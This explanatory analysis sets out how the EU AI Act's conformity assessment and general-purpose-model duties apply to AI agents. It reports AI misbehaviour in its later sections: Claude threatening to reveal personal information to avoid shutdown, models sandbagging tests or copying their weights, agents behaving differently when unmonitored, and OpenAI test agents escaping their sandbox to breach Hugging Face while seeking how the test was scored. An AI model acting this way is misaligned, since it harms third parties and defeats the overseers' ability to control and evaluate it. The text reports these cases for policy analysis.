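# Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act for general-purpose AI models and AI agents

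## What the AI Act assesses, and how conformity is shown

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) requires a conformity assessment for high-risk AI systems, but not for AI models or for AI agents as such. In a conformity assessment, the provider or an outside body establishes that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before anyone sells or uses it. Makers of lifts, toys and medical devices have long had to follow comparable procedures.

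A system can be high-risk in two ways. A system intended for a sensitive use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking or border control, is in principle high-risk. Under Article 6(1), a system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires a third-party assessment. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use and describes most AI systems as posing limited or no risk. An agent that ranks job applicants therefore needs an assessment, even if it runs on the same model as a meeting-room booking agent that needs none.

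### Models, systems and agents

A large language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that uses them to continue a given text. Under Article 3(63), it is a general-purpose AI model if it shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream products.

When the company then puts the model behind a chat window and adds user accounts, standing instructions and a filter for harmful requests, it has an AI system. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs (predictions, content, recommendations, decisions) that can influence physical or virtual surroundings. Under Recital 97, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

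Suppose the company also sells a version with access to a retailer's email account and customer database. When a customer complains about a late parcel, the software looks up the order, checks the refund policy, issues the refund and writes back. It chooses each step based on the previous result, and no employee approves any of them. Most people would call this an AI agent. It differs from the chat version in its tools and permissions, but the model weights may be identical.

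The Act does not define an agent, and the Commission thinks it doesn't need to. *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, from the Commission's help desk for companies, explains that an agent typically contains at least one general-purpose model and is also an AI system because it usually has some form of interface. The existing definitions of model and system therefore cover agents, and the rules for both apply to them.

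The text supports that reading, since the definition of an AI system already includes autonomy and effects on the surroundings. However, the Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary at this stage", and a help-desk answer does not bind courts. The definition also does not settle how requirements written for a system with a stated purpose apply to software that picks its own steps, and most of the difficulty with agents comes from that question.

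The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, added the term "Agentic AI" to the Act in July 2026. The term appears in the new Annex XIV, a list of codes that sets which types of system each outside assessor may assess. The annex gives agentic AI as an example of emerging technology that no other code covers, again without defining it. An agent running on a language model would seem to fit the code for generative systems as well, so the list is a poor guide to what an agent is.

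### Providers and deployers

The Act assigns most duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority in a professional setting.

Suppose firm A trains a language model, firm B builds a recruitment agent on it and sells the agent under B's brand, and a hospital uses the agent to shortlist nurses. Firm A is the provider of a model and has the separate duties set out in Chapter V. Firm B is the provider of a high-risk system and is responsible for the conformity assessment. The hospital is a deployer, so it must follow the instructions for use and put competent people in charge of oversight, but it does not assess conformity. A and B can be the same company, as when a model developer sells its own agents.

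B is responsible for the whole agent, although most of what the agent does depends on A's model. Article 25(4) requires B and its suppliers, including the supplier of a general-purpose model, to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help that B needs to comply. The agent's assessment so relies partly on evidence about a model that does not go through its own assessment.

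The role of provider can also change hands. Under Article 25(1), a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system already on the market if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. A company also becomes the provider if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. Since the 2026 amendments, the original provider must then supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. These duties don't apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The European Parliament and Council also made breaches of Article 25(2) and (4) subject to fines.

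### From legal requirement to CE marking

Under EU product-safety law, legislators write requirements in general terms, standards bodies turn them into technical specifications, and the maker shows that the product complies. Authorities mostly step in afterwards. The AI Act adopts nearly all of this arrangement.

Articles 8 to 15 set out the requirements for high-risk systems. Article 8 requires a system to comply with Articles 9 to 15 in light of its intended purpose and the state of the art.

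| Article | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management: the provider identifies, evaluates and reduces foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life. |
| 10 | Data governance: training, validation and test data are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and the provider checks them for bias. |
| 11 | Technical documentation: a file, ready before sale and kept current, demonstrates compliance. |
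| 12 | Record-keeping: the system logs relevant events automatically. |
| 13 | Transparency to deployers: instructions for use explain what the system can do, where it fails and how to read its output. |
| 14 | Human oversight: people can monitor the system, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity: the system performs at an appropriate level and withstands errors and attacks. |

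None of these articles sets an error rate or a test threshold. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the developer of a recruitment agent cannot tell from this how accurate the agent must be. Harmonised standards are meant to provide that detail. These are European standards that the recognised standards organisations write at the Commission's request.

Once the Commission has cited a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product that complies with it benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, since public authorities must then disprove conformity. Each cited standard has an annex that maps its clauses to the articles of the Act, so a provider can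 see which legal requirements the presumption covers. The Commission reviews a standard against the Act before citing it, and a standard that the standards bodies have published but the Commission has not cited gives no presumption of conformity.

Standards remain voluntary. A provider that does not use them must describe in its technical documentation how it met each requirement, and has no presumption of conformity if an authority disagrees. If suitable standards are not available, the Commission can adopt common specifications under Article 41, and following these gives the same presumption.

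For most uses in Annex III, the provider assesses its own system by internal control, the procedure in Annex VI. Certain biometric systems and many regulated products need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the task. In some of these cases, a provider may assess itself only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications, so this option depends on whether they are available. Whoever does the assessment also checks the quality management system that Article 17 requires the provider to run, which includes written policies and procedures for design, testing, data handling and incident reporting.

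If the result is positive, the provider draws up an EU declaration of conformity under Article 47, stating that the system meets the requirements and taking responsibility for that statement. It must keep the declaration available to authorities for ten years. The provider then affixes the CE marking. Because software has no casing to print it on, Article 48 provides for a digital marking that users can reach through the interface or a machine-readable code. For a system under internal control, the marking is the provider's own statement, and no authority or outside body need have examined the system beforehand, although people often take the marking for an official approval.

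Under Article 49, the provider of an Annex III system also registers itself and the system in an EU database before sale. Much of the database is public, but entries for areas such as policing and migration are restricted. Systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead.

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use after it is sold, following a monitoring plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The Commission must give providers guidance and a voluntary template for that plan by 2 September 2027. Providers must report serious incidents, and national market surveillance authorities can demand documents, order corrections or take a system off the market. A system that is substantially modified must be assessed again.

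The AI Office, the Commission's body for general-purpose models, will supervise many agents. Under the 2026 amendments, it has exclusive competence over systems whose provider, or another company in the same corporate group, developed the underlying model. Exceptions include systems related to Annex I products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. In the earlier example, national authorities would supervise B's recruitment agent, but the AI Office would supervise the same agent if A sold it itself.

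### When the duties apply

The duties arrive in stages, and the 2026 amendments moved the dates that matter most for conformity assessment.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the original list of prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models; rules on notified bodies |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Office enforcement of the model duties; transparency duties under Article 50, for example telling people that they are dealing with an AI system |
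| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions on AI-generated intimate images and child abuse material; marking of synthetic content by generative systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems under Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk systems under Annex I |

The model rules therefore became enforceable only this summer, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The requirements for high-risk systems are not yet enforceable. Annex III systems originally had to comply from 2 August 2026 and Annex I systems from 2 August 2027. The postponement gives Annex III systems sixteen more months and Annex I systems twelve.

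The amending regulation is dated 8 July 2026, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. According to a footnote in the pre-publication version, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Parliament took its position on 16 June and the Council decided on 29 June. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, wrongly puts adoption on 29 May, before either of those steps.

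In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council attribute the postponement to late standards, common specifications and other guidance, and to member states' slowness in setting up authorities and the national framework for conformity assessment. They judged that keeping the August 2026 date would have raised compliance costs more than that date could justify. This concedes a problem with the Act's design as well as its timetable, because the broad wording of Articles 9 to 15 presupposes standards that did not exist. The lawmakers urge the Commission to have its supporting measures ready "in due time", but the new dates are fixed, and nothing in the amended Article 113 moves them again if standards are delayed further.

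Lawmakers postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the requirements, and the duties of providers and deployers. They did not postpone Section 5, which contains the assessment procedure, so the procedure has formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, it does not yet cover any systems, because no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply.

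Article 111(2) also exempts some high-risk systems already on the market. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it may keep selling the same type without an assessment until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A recruitment agent that reaches the market in November 2027 could therefore remain on sale for years without a conformity assessment. It is less clear how many agents will benefit, because providers often replace the underlying model or add tools.

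Machinery no longer follows this timetable because the amendments moved it to the part of Annex I where sector law governs. The Commission must add matching AI requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

### The state of the standards

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two of the three recognised European standards organisations, to develop AI standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The Commission revised the request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August 2025, which they also missed, according to European Parliament Research. The request covers ten areas: risk management, data governance and quality, logging, transparency to users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

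One standard, EN 18286:2026 on quality management systems for providers, is finished. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July 2026. Some accounts date the standard to October, when the Commission cited it. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database that tracks digital regulation, the standard became applicable on 14 October 2026, when Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 appeared in the Official Journal. EN 18286 therefore has the citation required for a presumption of conformity.

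That presumption is narrow. EN 18286 supports compliance with Article 17, which places a duty on the provider's organisation. It does not establish that any particular agent has adequate logs or that a human can stop it. Articles 9 to 15 still have no cited standard, so CEN-CENELEC's statement that "This standard changes everything" overstates the effect of EN 18286.

For high-risk systems, Article 40(1) ties the presumption of conformity to the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III, but Article 17 is in Section 3. The European Commission's revised standardisation request likewise refers to Articles 9 to 15. The 2026 amendments left the wording of Article 40(1) unchanged but added a passage to Article 40(2) that mentions a presumption of conformity with both sections. The Commission clearly treats EN 18286 as a harmonised standard like any other, and a court would probably read the Act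 the same way.

The remaining standards were still in development in October 2026, though drafts exist for some of them. iTeh Standards' sales listing *prEN 18229-1* (2026) shows a draft on logging whose Slovenian edition dates from 1 July 2026, and its listing *prEN 18282* (2026) shows a draft on cybersecurity with the same date. Providers can build to these drafts now, but the final versions may differ. Existing international standards are imperfect substitutes. ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known standard for managing AI in an organisation, has aims and definitions that do not match the Act's, which is why the European Commission requested a European quality-management standard.

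Who should write the standards is disputed, because the drafters largely decide what will count as sufficient oversight or acceptable accuracy. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, JTC 21, drafts them. Its experts come from industry, academia and civil society and apply through national standards bodies. Commission officials observe but do not draft. The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, questioned the Commission about the transparency and inclusiveness of the drafting. The Commission replied that it reviews each finished standard and cites it only after a positive assessment. This evidently did not satisfy the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who pressed for more openness on 27 November 2026 (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

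As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested a standard for general-purpose models, although Article 40 allows for one and complying with it would give a presumption of conformity. The Commission instead points model providers to the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025, which it presents as a practical tool comparable to standards. However, in the recitals to the 2026 amendments, the European Parliament and Council state that such codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. A provider may still rely on a code to show that it meets its duties if the Commission has found that code adequate.

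## A general-purpose model supplied on its own

Suppose that firm A, the model developer in the earlier example, sells only access to its language model. Its customers' software sends text to A's servers through an application programming interface (API), and the servers return the model's continuation. Its customers include firm B, which builds its recruitment agent on the model, and a retailer whose agent handles refunds.

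Provider A needs no conformity assessment, declaration of conformity, CE marking or database entry, because the Act requires these only for high-risk systems. Under Recital 97, a provider can place a model on the market through an API or as a download. It is less clear whether A is supplying only a model if its servers also run web searches or execute code for customers, since these functions are part of what turns a model into an agent.

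A could not avoid the model rules by selling finished products instead. The law firm Taylor Wessing's guide *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that if a developer builds its model into its own system and sells that system, the Act treats the model as being on the market too.

Chapter V of the Act sets out what A must do instead. Every provider of a general-purpose model must prepare documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them and control large-scale risks. A does this work itself and can open its API without anyone's approval.

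### What every model provider must document

The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists the duties as amended. A provider must write technical documentation, keep it current and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. It must also give information to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. The minimum contents differ, with those for the technical documentation listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* and those for the information given to companies in the European Commission's *Annex XII*.

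| Information | For authorities (Annex XI) | For companies building on the model (Annex XII) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, release date, licence, architecture, number of parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Technical means needed to integrate the model | Yes | Yes |
| How the model interacts with outside hardware and software; maximum size of inputs and outputs | No | Yes |
| Training data | Type, origin and curation, plus the number of data points, how the provider obtained them, and checks for unsuitable sources and bias | Type, origin and curation |
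| Design choices and what the model optimises for | Yes | No |
| Training compute and energy consumption | Yes | No |
| Evaluation results | Yes, under Article 53 itself | No |

The last row matters most to B. Annex XII entitles B to know how much text the model can take in at once, but it does not mention error rates or tests of whether the model treats equally qualified men and women alike. B needs that kind of evidence for its own assessment. It can rely on a broader clause in Article 53, which requires the information to give system providers a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to comply with the Act. But the same provision also protects A's trade secrets, and it does not specify which interest takes priority when a test result is both useful to B and commercially sensitive. B may have to obtain such results through its supply agreement with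 A.

The Transparency chapter of the Code of Practice includes a standard Model Documentation Form for this paperwork, according to *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm AKD. Signatories undertake to fill in the form and keep it up to date, to provide relevant information, and to protect the quality and security of what they record. Authorities may ask for items from the form when they need them to check a high-risk system built on the model, so an inquiry into B's agent can lead to requests for A's documentation.

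Article 53 also requires A to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The policy must cover how A finds and respects rightsholders' opt-outs from text and data mining under the 2019 Copyright Directive. Signatories of the Code's Copyright chapter also undertake to reduce the risk of infringing output and to give rightsholders a contact for complaints. A policy does not prove that the training data were lawful, and a rightsholder who thinks they were not still has to rely on copyright law.

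Finally, A must publish a summary of the content it used for training, following a template from the AI Office. The summary must be "sufficiently detailed", but it doesn't have to list every item. A publisher may learn which large collections A used but not whether A used a particular book.

Some open-source providers do not have to write the documentation for authorities or for other companies. To qualify, they must release the model under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights along with information on architecture and usage. They must still provide the copyright policy and the training-data summary. The exemption does not apply if the model poses systemic risk. A does not qualify because it keeps its model's weights on its own servers. A company in B's position can freely inspect and test the weights of an exempt open model, but nobody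 has to give it the Annex XII information.

If A has no establishment in the EU, Article 54 requires it to appoint an authorised representative there before it offers the model. The representative checks that the documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers to the authorities. Open-source providers are also exempt from this requirement, unless their model poses systemic risk.

### When a model poses systemic risk

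Suppose A used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (ten trillion trillion basic calculations) to train the model. *Article 51* then presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The count is cumulative, so A cannot stay below the threshold by splitting its training into several runs.

Article 52 gives A two weeks to notify the Commission after the model crosses the threshold, or after A learns that it will. A may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite its training compute. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model still counts as one with systemic risk. The Commission publishes a list of models with systemic risk.

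The Commission can also give a model below the threshold the same status, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* reproduces the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, the number of users, and the model's performance in evaluations. The evaluation criterion, in point (e), includes how autonomous the model is and which tools it can access. The European Commission has written that these factors "can be decisive".

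Designation could therefore apply to a fairly small model trained to operate browsers and business software unusually well. The tool criterion is harder to apply to A because a model behind a bare API has no tools until a customer connects some, and Annex XIII does not specify whether customers' tools count. According to the European Commission, the AI Office intends to clarify how it will classify models and is drawing on work by the Commission's Joint Research Centre.

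The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter worry, by contrast, that the threshold will cover too many models. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. They cite estimates that hundreds of models could exceed 10^25 operations within a few years, many of them far from the frontier. They want the Commission to raise the threshold, use measures other than compute, or make it quick to contest the presumption. The Commission can amend the threshold by delegated act. Until it does, a provider of a large but unremarkable model can escape the presumption only by contesting it under Article 52.

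For a model with systemic risk, A has four further duties, set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. It must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The article does not specify which risks to consider or how much risk is too much. The Safety and Security chapter specifies which risks to consider, but leaves the provider to decide much of what level of risk is acceptable.

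### From the safety framework to the decision to release

Under the chapter, A starts by writing a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it will manage systemic risk across all its models. The framework sets the points at which A will run lighter tests during development, the criteria for acceptable risk, and the safeguards that each level of risk requires. In it, A also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier it has reached so far. A must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release, then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. Once the model is on the market, A must review the framework at least every twelve months, checking whether it is still adequate and whether A has followed it.

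A then identifies the risks of the particular model. Four are compulsory for every signatory:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably steer, change or switch off a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

A must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and write scenarios for each risk it identifies. The chapter lists features that can create risk, and many of them describe agents: operating autonomously, planning over long periods, using a computer, evading oversight, and colluding with other AI systems. The list also includes a model's access to tools and the degree of human oversight in its expected use.

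In the analysis, A gathers outside information, evaluates the model, works out how each scenario could unfold, and estimates the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate". A's own evaluators should generally have at least 20 business days for a given risk. Independent external evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already found safe or A has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

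The testing rules at least partly settle the question about tools that Annex XIII leaves open. A must evaluate the model with tools and scaffolding equivalent to those it is expected to be used with. Scaffolding is the software around a model that stores its notes, passes it the results of its actions and prompts it to take the next step. The rule covers systems that A has planned or considered for the model, and systems that A knows already use similar models, unless A can rule out the same use of its own. A therefore has to build or borrow agents for its tests, although it sells none. It must also guard against sandbagging, where a model recognises a test and deliberately performs below its ability.

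A continues to collect evidence after release. Companies that sell their own agents must monitor the model inside those agents. A sells no agents, so it depends on customer reports, analysis of API traffic, rewards for people who find flaws, and outside research. It must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards and any written reasoning the model produces before its answer.

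A decides whether to release the model using criteria that it writes itself. For each compulsory risk, A defines measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. For loss of control, one tier might be that the model can copy itself to an outside server without help. A then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements in capability and safeguards that fail. If the risk is too high, A must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

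This resembles internal control for high-risk systems in that the provider judges its own work. But B must show that its agent meets Articles 9 to 15, however vague these are, while A must justify limits it chose itself. Two developers could set different tiers for loss of control and both follow the Code, if each justified its choice.

The safeguards depend on the risks. The chapter's examples include filtering training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring inputs and outputs, and giving access to vetted customers first. Another example is tools for a safer "ecosystem" of agents, such as ways to identify which model is acting.

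A's security must at least withstand a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It must also protect against insiders, including the model itself if it tries to copy its weights out of A's systems. A is exempt from the security commitment if its model is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, since thieves would then gain little.

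### The Model Report and the people responsible

The results go into a Safety and Security Model Report, the closest model-level equivalent to the technical file for a high-risk system. The report describes the model and how A intends it to behave, including which instructions take priority and which requests it should refuse. It explains why A considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would fail. It also contains the evaluation results, the safeguards and their limitations, and any available reports from external evaluators. For each relevant evaluation, A must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs so that the AI Office can judge the results itself.

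The AI Office must have the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office considers A to be acting in good faith, it can accept an interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. The Office does not approve the report, and A does not need a reply before release.

A has to update the report when something seriously undermines the report's reasoning. The chapter's examples include access to more tools and a material change in how other systems use the model. If customers switch from using A's model to summarise documents to running it as an agent with access to payment systems, A may have to update the report even though it has changed nothing. For its most capable models, A must in any case send an updated report every six months, with some exceptions.

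Commitment 8 concerns who inside A answers for all this. Under Measure 8.1, A must allocate four responsibilities. One arrangement automatically satisfies the measure, provided it suits the scale of the risks:

| Responsibility | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Oversight of risk management | A committee of the supervisory board, or an independent body |
| Ownership of the risks | Executives who run the activities that create them, such as the head of research |
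| Support and monitoring | An executive who does not run those activities, such as a chief risk officer |
| Assurance that the process works | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside assurance where appropriate |

Adopting this arrangement is enough to comply with Measure 8.1, but not with the Act. Measure 8.2 requires A to give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 requires a healthy risk culture, which A can demonstrate by, for example, protecting employees who report concerns to the authorities.

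The wording is unclear enough that the European Commission published a report on it, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, on 28 October 2026. The report concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification. It interprets the measure by its wording, context and purpose, compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and offers a detailed checklist. The checklist is advisory, so A may organise itself differently. Since A must describe the allocation in its framework, it would be sensible to explain any departure from the checklist there.

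### What has no counterpart at model level

B must show that people can oversee its agent, understand its output, trace what it did and hold someone responsible for it. The model rules also deal with each of these, but for a different purpose.

**Human oversight.** Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems. If A's model reaches the systemic-risk level, A must show that it has considered how people might lose control of the model, tested for abilities such as evading oversight, and put safeguards in place. A does not have to appoint anyone to watch an agent at work, or provide a way to reverse an action or stop the agent mid-task. A's Model Report will not help the retailer notice if its agent starts refunding every order twice. If the model is below the systemic-risk level, A does not have to show anything about human control, because Article 53 does not mention it.

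**Transparency.** A must give information to authorities and to companies that build on the model, and publish the training-data summary. Under the Code, it also publishes summaries of its framework and Model Report, but only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. B must write the instructions for use required by Article 13, and A has no equivalent duty. B and the retailer, rather than A, must tell people that they are dealing with AI, because they provide the systems that people interact with.

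**Record keeping.** The Code requires A to keep its main safety documentation for at least ten years after release and its incident records for at least five. These records describe the model and A's decisions about it. Chapter V has no equivalent to the automatic event logs of Article 12, and the Code lists logging inputs and outputs only as one possible monitoring method. This can cause trouble for B if A hides the model's intermediate reasoning from customers, as some developers do. B's logs would then show what the agent did without the reasoning that preceded it. Only A could have kept that reasoning, and Chapter V does not require A to keep it for B's benefit.

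**Accountability.** A has to name the people responsible for systemic risk and give the AI Office its reasons for releasing the model. But it does not sign a declaration of conformity or need the quality management system that Article 17 requires of B. Commitment 8 includes some similar requirements, but only for systemic risk and only for signatories. A provider of a smaller model has no comparable evidence of accountability.

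### The legal weight of the Code

Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), only compliance with harmonised standards gives a presumption of conformity. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal analysis of how the Act applies to agents, says that following the Code does too, but the Code itself states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The AI Office could therefore accept that A followed every measure in the Code and still find that A breached Article 55, for instance because A overlooked an obvious risk.

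The Code still has considerable practical value. A provider that does not follow it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. The Commission has also issued guidelines on the scope of the model rules. It acknowledges that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but it will base its enforcement on the interpretation in the guidelines.

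Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the full Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the documentation and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign but has the same legal duties as the others.

### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power over Chapter V, and the Commission entrusts the work to the AI Office. National authorities can ask it to act but cannot enforce the model rules. The main powers appear in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the amended Act.

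The Commission can demand the documentation that A has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and any further information it needs to judge compliance. If this information is not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including access to source code. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, without first suspecting a breach.

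Depending on the outcome, the Commission can require A to comply with Articles 53 and 54, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can require risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. A can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission can impose a fine only if it finds that the provider intentionally or negligently breached the Act, withheld information or supplied false information, refused access to the model, or failed to carry out a required measure.

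B can also help with enforcement. According to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026), companies that build on a model can lodge a reasoned complaint against its provider, and the AI Office has opened a dedicated channel for them. B could, for example, complain that the provider refused to share information about the model's known weaknesses, though it may be reluctant to complain about a supplier it depends on. Employees of model providers can report possible violations through a separate whistleblower tool.

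Staffing is thin for powers of this kind. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began. A year earlier, the chairs of the Safety and Security chapter had backed a proposal for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for implementing the Act as a whole. The gap is large, though the figures may not count the same jobs. If nobody has time to check a Model Report, it gives the public much less assurance than the length of the chapter suggests.

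### Whether the model rules are enough for agents

Many of an agent's dangerous abilities come from its model, so there is a good case for addressing them in the model. Gardhouse and colleagues are critical of the Act overall but accept this for some risks. They argue that stopping a model from reproducing sensitive training data is more reliable than having every agent developer build its own filter. Unlike B, A can also retrain the model and see reasoning that A hides from customers. The model rules also cover more than chatbots, because the Code requires A to test the model with realistic tools.

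In one such test, Anthropic gave its model Claude a broad goal and access to the emails of a simulated firm. Claude read in the emails that managers planned to shut it down, and threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the plan. A developer that finds such behaviour before release can try to correct it for every customer at once. A reassuring result is harder to interpret. Research cited by Gardhouse and colleagues indicates that agents can behave well when they expect monitoring and differently when they do not.

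The opposing argument is that A cannot foresee every combination of tools, instructions and surroundings in which its model will work. Gardhouse and colleagues use another Anthropic experiment to show how much these matter. In 2025, the company had Claude run a small office shop, where it sold metal cubes below cost and gave employees steep discounts when they asked. Anthropic later repeated the trial with more capable models and a second agent as supervisor, and the shop in its own offices did much better. At the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. The results at Anthropic were therefore a poor guide to how the system would perform at the newspaper, although two shops are a small sample and newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes.

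The Act also leaves out agents like the one that ran the shop. Giving away a few games consoles is not a systemic risk, and shopkeeping is not a high-risk use under Annex III, so no one would have had to show in advance that the agent could do the job or that a person could stop it in time. The Safety and Security chapter does not fill this gap, since its recitals limit it to models with systemic risk and exclude AI systems. Even the documentation that A keeps on how other systems use its model need only cover what A knows.

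Regulation of catastrophic risks such as large cyberattacks should start with the model, because the same capability reaches every customer. The model rules offer little protection against the ordinary harms that an agent can do in a particular job. B's recruitment agent will also have to meet the high-risk requirements from December 2027. Those requirements will not apply to the retailer's refund agent, so the retailer's customers will have to rely on consumer and contract law if it goes wrong.

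## The 2026 break-in by OpenAI's test agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No customer had bought these agents, and OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the activity. Most duties under the Act depend on a provider placing a model or system on the market, so whether the Act applies to the incident is disputed.

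### What happened

The main sources are OpenAI's own account and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, the 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved.

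METR found that roughly 1,200 agents used an improvised message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concludes that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored, while OpenAI puts more weight on their search for ready-made solutions.

The agents reached the internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's internal systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran commands on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data to public pages. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence that public models were tampered with. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach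 of Hugging Face systems, companies say* (2026).

OpenAI had earlier warnings. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced it to the evaluation, but the on-call responders advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, responders found that someone had gained administrator access to an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed the tests two days later. It discovered the agents' activity only after another alert on 19 July. It linked the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed it publicly the next day.

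OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot". In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response, and estimates that the monitoring it now runs on agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

### The exclusion for research and testing

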